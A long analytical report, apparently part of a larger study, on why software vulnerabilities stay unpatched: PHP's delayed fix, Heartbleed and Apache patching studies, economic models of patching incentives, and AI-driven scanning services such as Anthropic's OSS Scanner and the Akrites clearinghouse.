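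The coverage measure would have missed PHP's memory flaw. The Foundation's summary of the 2024 audit reports that the developers had addressed every issue it identified, which would make coverage 17 out of 17 for the findings that affected security. The memory flaw was not on that list because a developer noticed it while repairing another finding. It would not have counted under Sistany's rule anyway, since nobody had confirmed that an attacker could use it. Adding it would have lowered coverage only to 94%, and a buyer would have found either number reassuring. Sistany allows separate figures for severe flaws, but in 2024 nobody knew how severe this one was. A list of suspected problems whose repair had stalled, with the age of each, would have been more useful to PHP's users, though publishing it would also have helped attackers.

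The case does support another of Sistany's claims, that writing a patch is seldom what delays a repair. He says the expensive parts are working out what a change will break, adapting it to older versions and getting users to upgrade, though he admits that he knows of no published breakdown of costs that would prove this. PHP's team had several candidate repairs and could not choose among them. But writing a good patch for such central code is difficult too, as the team found when it had to redo an incomplete fix in November.

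### What PHP lacked

PHP had plenty of help finding flaws, including a paid audit, a scan with one of the strongest available models and a further audit by Calif. Its security team received more reports than it could comfortably handle. The team consists of volunteers and developers paid by the Foundation, and a person tries to reproduce each report before anyone gives a verdict (Daubois, 2026, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*). Between 1 July and mid-October, the team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that proved invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. Much of this work needed the few people who understood the engine well enough to repair it.

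A law requiring projects to scan their code would have changed little here, because PHP's developers were already scanning and had known about the flaw before they started. They needed enough experts with free time and someone with the authority to choose an imperfect fix.

The strongest objection to this conclusion is that the repair moved quickly only after another discovery. The reports of August 2026 proved that attackers could use the flaw, which made it easier to accept the drawbacks of a fix. Without AI-assisted work, the memory flaw might still be unfixed. AI scanning did contribute evidence, but the evidence came late and concerned a flaw the team already knew. If Calif could build an attack in under two weeks, an attacker with similar tools might do the same. The team had ten weeks to finish a repair that it had failed to settle in two years. In 2025 it could have chosen one of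 the repairs, watched for problems and corrected them in later releases.

The Foundation has changed the arrangements that caused the delay. The security team has begun moving to majority decisions, and the Foundation expects serious flaws with stalled repairs to reach its leadership much sooner. One developer joined in July to help handle reports and another in September to strengthen the code. The Foundation says that without its funding, several people could not have worked full time on the October repair. If five people did so for the whole ten weeks, the repair took about one person-year, which is little work compared with the harm of hundreds of websites going offline.

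## From Heartbleed to the 2026 data: who installs patches, and how fast

In October 2026, at least 758,000 internet addresses ran versions of PHP too old to receive the emergency fix. More often, a free patch is available for the system, but its owner installs it months late or never. Researchers have measured this delay several times since the Heartbleed flaw of 2014, and economists have tried to explain why sensible people accept it.

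### Heartbleed and Log4Shell

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL that let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, which could contain passwords and encryption keys. Google found it on 21 March 2014, and the security firm Codenomicon found it independently 12 days later. OpenSSL announced the flaw and released the patch on 7 April.

For *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues started scanning two days after that. They scanned the million most popular websites and random samples of 1% of all public internet addresses, sending each server a harmless malformed request that a vulnerable server answers and a repaired one ignores. A bug in their scanner mislabelled between 6.5% and 10.5% of vulnerable servers as safe, so the true vulnerability rates were slightly higher than the published ones.

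An estimated 24% to 55% of popular sites with encrypted connections had the flaw at the start. The largest sites reacted fast. At least 44 of the top 100 had been vulnerable, but only five still were after 22 hours, and none after 48. By then 11.5% of the wider group remained vulnerable. That share fell to 3.1% by 4 June, with little change after the first two weeks. Attackers were quicker than most owners. Traffic recordings from four networks showed no attempt to use Heartbleed before the announcement, and the first came less than 22 hours after it.

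Owners also had to replace their encryption certificates, since an attacker might already have copied the keys. Of the popular sites still vulnerable on 9 April, 73% installed the patch within a month but only 10% replaced their certificates. One in seven of the sites that replaced them reused the old key, so the new certificate gave no protection if that key had been stolen.

With Heartbleed, the owner of a server could usually update OpenSSL directly. Log4Shell, disclosed in December 2021, was harder to fix because the flaw was in Log4j, a component that Java programs use to write their logs. Many owners had Log4j only because a product they had bought contained it, often inside another component, so they had to wait for each maker in the chain. If each of three makers independently has a 60% chance of passing on a fix within a month of receiving it, there is about a 22% chance that all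 three do so and the end user has the fix within three months. After studying the response, a US government review board predicted in 2022 that vulnerable copies would stay in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

### Eighteen years of web servers

Heartbleed was famous, so it probably shows patching at its best. *Navigating Software Vulnerabilities* (Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein, 2024) looked at ordinary updates in more than 150,000 medium and large US organisations that used the Apache web server between 2000 and 2018. The Internet Archive's saved copies of websites include what each server reported about its software, which shows roughly when an organisation changed versions. Apache is free, and in those years it had 28 severe flaws and 115 updates.

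According to *Software Vulnerability Management* (2024), NBER's summary of the study, 68% of the organisations ran a version with a known severe flaw in an average month. For 57%, a repaired version was already available, so delays by Apache's developers explain little of the problem. The researchers' earlier draft, *Upgraded Software and Embedded Improvements* (2024), tracks a severe flaw that Apache repaired in July 2006. Just after the release, 92% of the organisations were running a vulnerable version. That share then fell by less than two percentage points a month and was still above 30% three years later.

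These figures are probably too high, because they are based on version numbers. Linux distributions often fix a flaw in an old version without changing its number, so a patched server can look vulnerable. Some flaws also matter only in certain configurations. The comparisons between organisations are more reliable, as long as the error is similar for each.

Organisations with the most to lose did not patch first. High-traffic sites were three to five percentage points more likely to run a version with a severe flaw that Apache had already fixed. Banks, hospitals and government bodies did not differ consistently from other organisations, and a data breach in the same state or industry hardly changed what others did. Ease of updating mattered more. Organisations whose sites ran on a large cloud provider were 11 to 20 percentage points less likely to have an old flaw. But a great deal of the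 variation came from lasting differences between organisations, such as habits and culture, that the researchers could not observe.

The same firm also installs some updates faster than others, depending on what they contain. In the draft, each additional severe flaw fixed in a release raised the monthly rate of updating by 8% to 19%, while each additional minor one lowered it by 6% to 9%. Organisations installed small updates within their current major version at more than three times the rate at which they moved to a new major version. They responded to how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw, but not consistently to how much damage it could do.

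### More patching in 2025, and a larger backlog

The most recent broad measurement is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which examines flaws in the US government's KEV catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. It covers more than 13,000 organisations, according to CyberScoop. Sistany also reports the share of flaws that organisations had not touched.

| KEV vulnerabilities | 2024 | 2025 |
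|---|---|---|
| Fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Partly fixed | 50% | 58% |
| Untouched | 12% | 16% |
| Median time to full repair | 32 days | 43 days |

The middle row is what remains after subtracting the other two. It is the largest group in both years, which fits with patch installation inside a company being close to a weakest-link problem. If a company has 100 machines and each has a 99% chance of getting the patch, the chance that all 100 get it is 37%.

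The security company Qualys supplied more than a billion of the underlying records. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026) counts instances, meaning one flaw on one machine. Four weeks after a flaw entered the catalogue, 27% of instances were still open in 2024 and 35% in 2025. Organisations closed instances as quickly as before, with the median time among closed instances staying at nine days, but the number of instances grew by 78%, from 296 million to 527 million.

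On these figures, organisations closed about 343 million instances within four weeks in 2025, 59% more than the 216 million or so in 2024, but the number left open more than doubled, from about 80 million to 184 million. Some of the growth may come from Qualys having more customers or scanning more of their machines, which would exaggerate the increase in work for any one organisation. Verizon's own count is less affected by this problem. TechTarget reports that the median organisation had 16 KEV flaws to deal with, up from 11.

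Abbasi concludes that manual patching has reached a limit that more staff or tools cannot raise. Qualys sells automated patching, and his own figures don't fit the claim well. Patching got faster in both 2023 and 2024 before falling back to its 2023 level, so organisations had already patched faster than the supposed limit. The simpler reading is that they expanded their capacity by more than half in a year, but the work grew faster.

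AI scanning probably had little to do with this increase. Verizon's data end in the autumn of 2025, before Claude Mythos Preview existed and before the 2026 surge in AI-found flaws. Organisations were already falling behind on patching before that surge.

Unpatched flaws overtook stolen passwords as the most common entry point in the breaches Verizon studied, rising from 20% to 31% of breaches in a year. Attacks on Heartbleed began within a day of its announcement, and attacks on the PHP flaw began before the patch was out. An organisation that takes the median 43 days to patch is therefore exposed for about six weeks after attackers are able to exploit the flaw.

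### Why too few people patch

Installing a patch mainly protects the person who installs it, but when an attack spreads from one unpatched machine to the next, patching also protects others, because a patched computer can't pass the attack on. In 2017 such an attack reached Britain's National Health Service, which had not installed a month-old update, and hospitals cancelled thousands of operations.

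*Network Software Security and User Incentives* (August and Tunca, 2006) models how people decide whether to use a program and whether to patch it. Patching has a fixed cost, mostly time and trouble. People who don't patch face a risk that grows with the number of others who don't, and they lose more if the program is worth more to them. Too few people patch because they ignore the risk their unpatched machines create for others.

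As a simplified example, suppose 1,000 people could use a free program, and its value to them is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Patching costs 8. Anyone who doesn't patch loses, on average, a fraction of the program's value equal to half the share of people who are unpatched. Without a subsidy, the 400 people who value the program least don't patch. Each of them then expects to lose 20% of its value, which is exactly 8 for the person who values it at 40. The group would be better off with about 327 people unpatched. A rebate of 2.7 for each installed patch, about a third of its cost, would bring the number down to that level.

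Now suppose patching costs 30 and the danger is ten times greater, so that when 20% of people are unpatched, an unpatched user expects to lose everything the program is worth to them. Then 700 people patch, and about 200 use the program unpatched and gain nothing from it, because each of them raises the risk for the others. A rebate doesn't help, since it mainly attracts people for whom the program is worth less than the patch costs. A fee of 6.25 for using the program works better. With the fee, the 250 people who value the program least don't use it, and only 150 people use it unpatched. Those 150 face less risk and gain something from the program.

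| Total value to the 1,000 people, after losses and patching costs | Cheap patch, low risk | Costly patch, high risk |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 43,600 | 24,500 |
| All users must patch | 42,320 | 24,500 |
| Best rebate | 43,742 | 24,500 (none helps) |
| Best usage fee | 43,626 | About 25,220 |

August and Tunca found this pattern for free software. A tax on use works best unless security risk and patching cost are both low, in which case a rebate for patching works best. For paid software, a rebate works best when risk and patching cost are both high, and doing nothing works best when either is low. The results presumably differ because the price already keeps out the people who value the software least and would leave it unpatched.

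Compulsory patching is never the best policy in the table, and August and Tunca found that it generally lowers both profits and the total benefit to society. It forces users who value the software at 9 to spend 8 on protecting it, and those who value it at 7 give it up.

The result depends on the model's assumption that every victim is a user of the software who chose to take the risk. But when attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, through a flaw for which a patch had been available for two months, they exposed the data of more than 143 million people who had not chosen Equifax's server software. If the model included losses like theirs, an obligation to patch would look much better, at least for organisations that hold other people's data.

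The Apache study raises a different problem for usage fees. The model predicts that the people who value the software most will patch, and a fee works by removing the others. But among real organisations, the busiest websites patched slightly less than the rest, so a fee would push out small users who may be no worse at patching than large ones. Murciano-Goroff and colleagues conclude that making patching cheaper or easier would probably do more than increasing what organisations stand to lose by not patching, which favours rebates, training and help with moving to managed hosting. A fee on open-source software would be impractical anyway, because the licence lets anyone copy it for free.

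*Market Segmentation and Software Security* (August, Dao and Kim, 2018) proposes that commercial vendors sell the right not to patch. The cheaper default version would update itself, and customers who wanted to choose when to install updates would pay extra. In the paper's model, this leaves far fewer machines unpatched. According to the abstract, it can still make society worse off when automatic updating already costs little, because the vendor uses the new price to push some customers out of the market. Free software has no price to discount, so its maintainers can offer automatic updates but can't charge people who turn them off.

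### When publishing a fix does harm

Rescorla worried that a published fix endangers everyone who doesn't install it, and economists have modeled this problem in several ways. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modeled a vendor that decides when to release a patch and a public body that decides how long to keep the flaw secret. The vendor bears only part of its customers' losses, so it tends to take too long, and a publication deadline pushes it to release sooner. GNOME's 30-day embargo rests on the same logic. But the deadline helps only if people install the patch. *Internet Security Vulnerability Disclosure and Software Provision*, by Choi, Fershtman and Gandal, models a firm that decides how much to invest in quality, whether to announce flaws and what to charge, and customers who decide whether to buy and whether to patch. An announcement can therefore hurt customers who don't patch.

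Whether publishing a fix does more good than harm depends on how many people install it. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 2% chance of being attacked through a secret flaw, which means 20 expected victims. If 65% of them install the fix soon after publication, as in the 2025 figures, 350 remain exposed. Publication then reduces the number of victims if the risk to each of these 350 stays below about 5.7%, a little under three times the original 2%. At the 2024 rate of 73%, the risk could have risen to 3.7 times its original level before publication did net harm. Slower patching therefore weakens the case for publishing, even if the flaw and the attackers stay the same.

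This is Rescorla's argument about finding flaws, extended to include the share of people who patch. It weakens under the same condition. If attackers can find the flaw themselves with a scanner, the risk before publication rises above 2%, and publishing adds less to it.

Murciano-Goroff and colleagues cautiously conclude that, because so many firms ignore updates, it may be better for software makers to say less about the flaws a release repairs, particularly the minor ones. For open-source software this seems wrong in 2026, because attackers can read the patch's code and models can turn it into a working attack, as GLM 5.3 did with the Firefox fixes. Saying nothing in the release notes mainly keeps the information from users. It also removes a useful prompt to update, because in the same data organisations updated faster when a release repaired a severe flaw, and faster still when the flaw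 was easy to exploit. Separating security fixes from new features seems a better use of their findings, and it withholds no information from users.

Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* studied flaws published from 2017 to 2020, with data from nearly 500 organisations. When working attack code appeared before the patch, organisations took about ten days longer on average to repair the flaw. Some researchers argue that publishing attack code frightens people into patching, but these figures show no sign that it speeds up repairs. Among flaws that attackers used, those with public attack code saw nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without. The code doesn't necessarily cause all of that difference, because people may write it mainly for the flaws that are already most attractive to attackers.

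### What gets patches installed

The best evidence about notification comes from an experiment that Durumeric and colleagues ran on Heartbleed. Almost three weeks after the announcement, a full scan still found 588,686 vulnerable servers and devices. They left out embedded devices such as printers and firewalls, 56% of the total, because the owners probably had no patch to install. They then randomly split the addresses that networks publish for reporting abuse into two groups. They emailed the first group on 28 April with a list of its vulnerable servers and a link to instructions, and sent the second group the same email on 7 May.

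After one day, 20.6% of the first group had begun to patch, compared with 10.8% of the second, which had not yet been emailed. After eight days the figures were 39.5% and 26.8%, so the first group's rate was 47% higher. The second group caught up once it was emailed, and both levelled off at around 57%. Because the groups were assigned at random, the emails almost certainly caused the difference. The measure is generous because it counted a contact as having begun if a single server on its list was safe, and some contacts looked after thousands.

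Surprisingly, an email helped even though Heartbleed had been widely discussed for three weeks. The researchers sent a short survey to people who replied, and all 17 who answered it had known about the flaw and had already done something about it. Most often, they had missed some machines or had no direct control over them. This suggests that general publicity is a poor substitute for telling a particular person which of their machines is vulnerable. It also suggests that cheap scanning could help people install patches as well as discover flaws, if somebody used it to look for old versions on the internet instead of new flaws in source code. It is uncertain whether notices work as well for a flaw without a famous name, a doubt the researchers also raised.

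Handing patching over to a provider also works. Cloud customers in the Apache study did better than organisations that ran their own servers, although careful firms may be more likely to move to the cloud. Heartbleed gives more direct evidence. Ten networks, nearly all belonging to hosting companies, contained more than half of the vulnerable servers but under 9% of all encrypted servers. When a few of these companies patched on 22 and 23 April, the vulnerable share of the world's encrypted servers dropped from 4.6% to 2.6% in a day. Their decisions did more than weeks of separate decisions by thousands of owners. When one company installs patches for all its customers, installation starts to look like a best-shot problem.

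Automatic updates take this furthest, but they have drawbacks. In Government Technology, Tunca attributes the delays to the trouble of installing patches, which takes up users' time or that of paid IT staff. Automation removes most of that work. But people also wait because an update can break something, and a busy website loses more from an interruption than a quiet one, which may be why busy sites patched late. Automation also spreads a bad update as fast as a good one. The back door in xz would have reached far more machines if everyone had installed new versions on the first day. Installing small, separate security fixes automatically, with a short delay for critical systems, avoids much of this risk, and owners can decide about larger updates themselves.

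There is less evidence on deadlines. The US government sets its own agencies a deadline for fixing each flaw in the KEV catalogue, while most other organisations treat the catalogue as advice. Verizon's figures combine the two groups, so the poor result for 2025 is weak evidence on whether binding deadlines work. Abbasi describes a minority of organisations that patch likely targets before the government lists them. In 2025 they closed 63.7 million instances before listing, 30% more than in 2024. But the total number of instances grew faster, so the share patched early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

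### How much of scanning's benefit disappears here

The loss depends mostly on when attackers strike. According to Sistany, 60% to 70% of KEV vulnerabilities are still open a week after listing, in mature organisations as well as others. Abbasi's figures give 35% after four weeks and 9% in the long run. If all the attacks on a flaw came at an even rate over the first week, about 80% would hit an unpatched machine. If they were spread over four weeks, nearly 60% would, and if they came a year later, about 10% would. These estimates are rough because they are measured from the day the government lists a flaw, which may be well after the patch is released. They are also optimistic for flaws found by AI scanning. Most of these have not been used in an attack, so an administrator with a backlog will reasonably patch them last.

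Most of the findings are still held up before installation. Anthropic knew of patches for only about 12 in every 100 of the flaws it had reported to open-source projects by early November 2026, although some of the reports were only weeks old. If users install those patches at the 2025 rate for known-exploited flaws, about two-thirds of the installations will be done after four weeks. That would leave the equivalent of four flaws in every 100 with a patch that users have not installed, compared with 88 that had no known patch. A flaw with an uninstalled patch is more dangerous than one with no patch, because the patch is public and anyone can study it. When a project speeds up its repairs, fewer flaws lack a patch, but more have a public patch that some users have yet to install.

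## OSS-Fuzz and OSS Scanner: free scanning for projects that opt in

The unpatched flaws on Anthropic's list came from scans that were free for the projects. Google's OSS-Fuzz has offered free automated testing to open-source projects since 2016, and Anthropic modelled OSS Scanner on it in October 2026. OSS-Fuzz's longer record gives some idea of what a free service can do for projects that opt in.

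### Google's precedent

*Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with AI in OSS-Fuzz* (2024) describes how Google's service works. A project supplies a harness, a small program that passes a fuzzer's input to the part of the software being tested. Google then runs several fuzzers against the code continuously, automatically reports every crash, and periodically checks whether the project has fixed it. The computing is free, but someone in the project has to write the harness and keep it working as the code changes.

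Google accepts established projects that matter to infrastructure or to users' security, and decides case by case. It considers whether remote attackers can reach the code and how many users and other projects depend on it.

*An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021) covers 23,907 bugs in 316 projects from OSS-Fuzz's first four years or so. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) counts 72,660 reports from 1,201 projects by January 2025, of which 56,173 (77%) had the status "fixed". These counts include ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (Keller and Meyers, 2023) covers 44,102 reports. The median bug had been in the code for 324 days when the fuzzers found it, and projects then took a median of two days to deal with it.

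Nobody can say what share of eligible projects joined, because Google has no fixed list of them. It is also unclear how many member projects are still active. At least 1,125 of the 1,201 had made a repair, but a project that made one repair in 2018 counts the same as one that made repairs regularly up to 2025.

The repair figures are partly a result of selection. A team that applies for more bug reports, and writes a harness to get them, is more willing than most to fix bugs. Fuzzer reports are also easy to check, because maintainers can rerun the same input and see whether the program crashes. If Google sent the same reports to projects that had never asked for them, the share fixed would probably be well below 77%.

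### From Project Glasswing to OSS Scanner

Fuzzers mostly find flaws that make a program crash. AI models can also read the code, and they sometimes find flaws that years of fuzzing have missed. FFmpeg, a widely used package for encoding and decoding video, had received more than 400 reports from OSS-Fuzz by 2024. In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of its code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Launches Project Glasswing*.

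Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gave about 50 partners access to this model to examine their own software. In the first month, the partners found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and engaged six security firms to check the findings before reporting them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Others asked for the unchecked findings, and Anthropic had sent out 1,129 of these by 22 May.

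OSS Scanner, launched on 8 October, is for maintainers who want more reports. In *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission*, published the same day, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

*OSS Scanner: Anthropic verschiebt die Triage* ("Anthropic shifts the triage"), a 2026 article on the German site KIberblick, describes the application process and terms. A maintainer applies by adding a file to a public repository, and Anthropic checks by hand that the applicant is a core maintainer. The project provides the location of its code, a contact address and build instructions. This is less work than writing a harness because the model decides what to test. Maintainers can still specify which inputs to treat as hostile and how to rate severity.

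The project then receives a bundle of reports by email. Each report contains an explanation, a test that reproduces the flaw and, where possible, a proposed patch. AI agents check the findings before Anthropic sends them, but no person does. The terms make maintainers responsible for checking every report and patch, require them to keep a report secret until they have fixed the flaw, and cap Anthropic's liability at $1,000. A project can pause or leave by editing or deleting its file. Two days after launch, the program had nine members, including Bitcoin Core and Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs.

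### Deadlines, and reports without one

Unchecked reports have no publication deadline, but a 90-day period can begin if Anthropic later confirms a finding by hand. For reports that humans review, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the period from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws and to 45 for others, starting with reports made from 1 January 2027. IT之家's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026) ("AI finds flaws too fast") attributes the change to AI making it more likely that other researchers will find the same flaw. The old period assumed that this was unlikely and that a flaw could stay private for a long time.

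A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days, and Anthropic says it may allow longer for unusually difficult fixes. If a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. Serious reports that have already passed the old deadline get another 30 days, and from 1 January Anthropic will publish any still unfixed.

Catanzaro found that GNOME maintainers either fixed a flaw within about three weeks or never fixed it, so a 30-day deadline does little harm there. The deadline is harder on a project with dozens of queued reports, whose users could see several unfixed flaws published in the same month.

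Members of OSS Scanner do not face this pressure until Anthropic confirms a finding. KIberblick agrees that a deadline on unchecked output would be unfair, but notes that a real flaw can then sit in a mailbox while nobody asks about it and users don't know it exists. Starting the period when a maintainer confirms a flaw would not solve this, because maintainers could delay the deadline by leaving reports unread. Anthropic might do better to have people review the oldest unanswered reports of serious flaws first.

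### How accurate the reports are

Anthropic had penetration testers, specialists who attack systems with the owner's permission, assess 97 findings from an early version of the scanner across 48 projects. The model had rated all 97 high or critical. Pogorelec reports that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for an ordinary disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was false. By comparison, about 85% of the reports curl received in April 2026 did not describe a vulnerability.

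KIberblick notes that the testers normally check Anthropic's own reports, and that the check left out findings rated medium or low. In May the model had rated only 6,202 of its 23,019 candidates high or critical, so a project that received everything would get mostly findings of the kind the check left out.

The sample also measures only whether flaws are real, not whether their severity ratings are right. In the larger check of Claude Mythos Preview's findings in May, reviewers confirmed 1,587 flaws but agreed with the model's high or critical rating for only 1,094 of them. The model had overrated nearly a third of the confirmed flaws, so a maintainer who followed its ranking would spend a good deal of time on less serious problems.

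Individual projects report a similar mixture. Todd Ouska of wolfSSL, an encryption library, told Anthropic that 72 of 74 reports were valid and that five became CVEs. Most of the other 67 valid reports were presumably bugs worth fixing but of little use to an attacker. Stenberg wrote that the scanner had found one of the worst curl vulnerabilities of the past few years. This may be the HIGH-severity flaw that curl fixed on 14 October. If so, repeated scanning helped, because the first scan with Claude Mythos Preview had found only one LOW-severity flaw in curl.

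### From findings to fixes

Anthropic publishes a dashboard that tracks its findings from discovery to repair. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the figures for May.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
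| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Of the 5,087 findings reported by November, 3,225 had gone to maintainers without outside review. The other 1,862 came through the security firms, although the firms had confirmed 6,009. Some of the difference consists of duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, but Anthropic says many other confirmed bugs were waiting because it lacked the capacity to report them.

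Between the two dates, the firms reviewed about 27 findings a day while the models added about 91. At the firms' pace, checking the findings that nobody had reviewed or sent out by November would take nearly three years, even if the models found nothing more. A finding can be any crash or suspected flaw, so the queue holds fewer real vulnerabilities than findings.

Repair is slower still. Each week over the period, maintainers received about 149 new reports and patched about 23 flaws, so the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. The share of reports with a patch rose from 6% to 12%, as maintainers had more time to fix the older ones, but the share they had acknowledged fell from 91% to 71%. Anthropic links the acknowledgement figures to the larger number of reports that maintainers now receive from all sources.

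The dashboard covers only Anthropic's own programme. It leaves out the flaws that Glasswing partners found in their own products and any found with other companies' models. It probably also misses some patches, because maintainers may fix a flaw without announcing it.

Three of the dashboard's totals, including the number of reports sent, were also lower in November than in October. Anthropic (2026) explains on the dashboard's information page that many of the findings it had reported turned out to duplicate its other findings. According to KIberblick's October article, maintainers had received almost 5,000 unchecked reports on request, compared with 3,225 on the November dashboard. If the two figures count the same thing, about a third of the unchecked reports later dropped out of the count, and maintainers may already have spent time on some of them. Judging by the sample of 97, only about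 one finding in nine would have been already known or a duplicate.

Outsiders can at least check that Anthropic doesn't alter its record of findings. Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report, a kind of fingerprint that reveals nothing about the flaw. Once the details are public, anyone can compute the hash again and compare the two.

### A hundred developers, or one

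While testing Claude Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its April 2026 release, Firefox 150. By one account, the work took more than 100 developers about two months, an average of fewer than three fixes each.

radare2, a free tool for analysing compiled programs, has more than a million lines of code and is mainly the work of one person, who writes under the name pancake. pancake (2026), in *Myths in R2Land*, describes having an AI agent fill in the OSS Scanner application. Two weeks later an email arrived with 372 reports, and pancake, who could reproduce them, saw no false ones.

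If each report took four hours to check, as assumed for curl, 372 reports would take about nine months of full-time work. Tests that reproduce the flaw make checking much quicker. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, quoted by Pogorelec, says an engineer can verify a report immediately when it comes with a working exploit. But even at 15 minutes each, the reports would take 93 hours to check, or more than four months for a volunteer with five hours a week, not counting repairs. The project's own policy is to fix and disclose every known vulnerability within 24 hours.

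The reports did not overwhelm the project, because pancake's employer, the security company NowSecure, agreed to free up a couple of weeks for the work. With help from several AI models, pancake fixed about 200 of the flaws in four days. The proposed patches often needed reworking because they fixed a symptom instead of the cause or left similar bugs in nearby code. Searching for similar bugs expanded the 372 reports to roughly 1,500 findings, including duplicates and problems that would need a redesign.

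The GitHub and Microsoft pilot that Wolf and Cochran describe cut thousands of raw findings to about 16 checked reports per project. Maintainers probably learned of fewer real flaws than a raw scan would have given them, but they didn't have to sort the findings themselves. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes an arrangement in between. The foundation's central security and tooling teams scanned 230 of its repositories in three days in August 2026, using Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, then passed the findings to the projects through its usual disclosure process.

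### Who benefits from an opt-in service

The case for OSS Scanner is that it gives projects that could not afford or get access to a strong model the same scans as a large company. Joining is voluntary, so the reports go to people who want them and are more likely to act on them. Projects that stay out still get human-reviewed reports.

KIberblick mainly criticizes the service for helping the projects that need it least. Anthropic recommends it to projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, such as OpenSSL or the database PostgreSQL. A library maintained by two people in the evenings has to wait until a reviewer has time for its findings.

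Suppose ten libraries each contain 20 flaws that a scanner can find. Five have paid staff who repair 90% of the flaws they learn about. Volunteers run the other five and can repair only four flaws per library each year. Scanning the staffed libraries leads to 90 repairs in a year, while scanning the volunteer-run libraries leads to 20 and leaves 80 flaws known but unrepaired. A sponsor who wants the most repairs per scan should choose the staffed libraries, and Anthropic's recommendation makes sense for the same reason.

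But the two groups started with 100 flaws each, and after a year the staffed libraries would have ten while the volunteers' libraries would still have 100. An application that uses all ten libraries would have 110 flaws instead of 200. It would be safer, but by much less than the 45% fall suggests, because an attacker may need only one flaw. The list of members is also public, so attackers can see which libraries have not joined. The volunteers need help with repairs more than they need scans, and that help costs the sponsor more than computing does.

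radare2 shows that the division is not strict. It is one person's hobby project, and it got in and benefited, but only because an employer paid for the time. A project whose maintainer works for a company with no interest in security could receive the same 372 reports and repair very few of them.

Anthropic could show how much selection matters by publishing separate patch rates for members of OSS Scanner and for other projects. Even a much higher rate among members would not prove that joining helps, because members are the projects with time to spare. Comparing each project's repairs before and after it joined would be more informative. When more projects apply than Anthropic can scan at once, it could also scan them in random order and compare those scanned early with those still waiting.

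### Relying on one supplier

OpenAI runs comparable programmes. Patch the Planet gave PHP a specialist auditor, Calif, whereas OSS Scanner would have sent it a bundle of unchecked reports. pancake had early access to OpenAI's Daybreak and had fixed everything Daybreak found before joining OSS Scanner. Google's OSS-Fuzz still runs, and a project can belong to both it and Anthropic's service.

Having a single supplier has some advantages. Maintainers deal with one sender and can agree on a pace. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* promises not to send a project large numbers of findings without first trying to agree on a pace the maintainer can sustain. One supplier can also recognise its own duplicates, though Anthropic did so late. Several suppliers can't recognise duplicates of each other's findings if they keep those findings secret from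 one another. OSS-Fuzz has run for about ten years, so a company can keep a free service of this kind going for a long time.

But Anthropic can end a project's membership at any time, and a government may also intervene. In June 2026, US export-control directives led Anthropic to disable customers' access to Claude Fable 5, a newly released model, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026). The confidential reports are also stored in one place, so a single theft could expose unrepaired flaws in hundreds of projects. And if most important projects use the same model, their scans probably miss the same flaws.

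pancake's experience suggests that a second supplier adds something, since Anthropic's scan found 372 flaws in code already cleaned up with OpenAI's help. This is weak evidence, because the later model may simply have been better and the code had changed in the meantime.

Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* reports that the company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published findings with smaller, cheaper public models. Aisle knew what to look for, which makes the task easier, but the result suggests that a project that lost access to Anthropic's service would keep some ability to scan. Even with access, a project has good reason to run an open-weight model on its own code occasionally, because attackers can use the same model, which makes its findings the most urgent to fix.

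## Akrites and Gold Eagle: pooling reports and repairs

When several companies scan the same library without sharing their findings, its maintainers have to work out which reports describe the same flaw. A clearinghouse collects reports from many finders and does that work once. It can also check each flaw, write and test a patch, and warn the people who need to install it. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many open-source projects, announced a clearinghouse called Akrites on 25 June 2026. The US government announced its own, Gold Eagle, on 14 July.

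Pooling also keeps companies from separately repairing their own copies of the same library, sometimes with conflicting patches. The founders of Akrites make this argument in an open letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, and add that every extra party that knows about an unfixed flaw makes a leak more likely.

### From report to patch at Akrites

The Linux Foundation (2026) names 19 founding organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Cisco, Red Hat, JPMorganChase and Vodafone, and counts Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub as one. Poireault (2026) reports in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* that each member pays a fee on one of three tiers and lends one to ten engineers. Alpha-Omega, which helped PHP with scanning, provides seed money, but the founding release doesn't give the amount.

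Christopher Robinson, the technical head of Akrites, traces the idea to a plan from four or five years earlier that included a shared response team. In TFiR's *AI Finds Open Source Vulnerabilities in Hours*, he says the need wasn't obvious then. It became obvious when programmes such as Glasswing suddenly gave companies hundreds of findings in other people's code that they had no good way to deliver.

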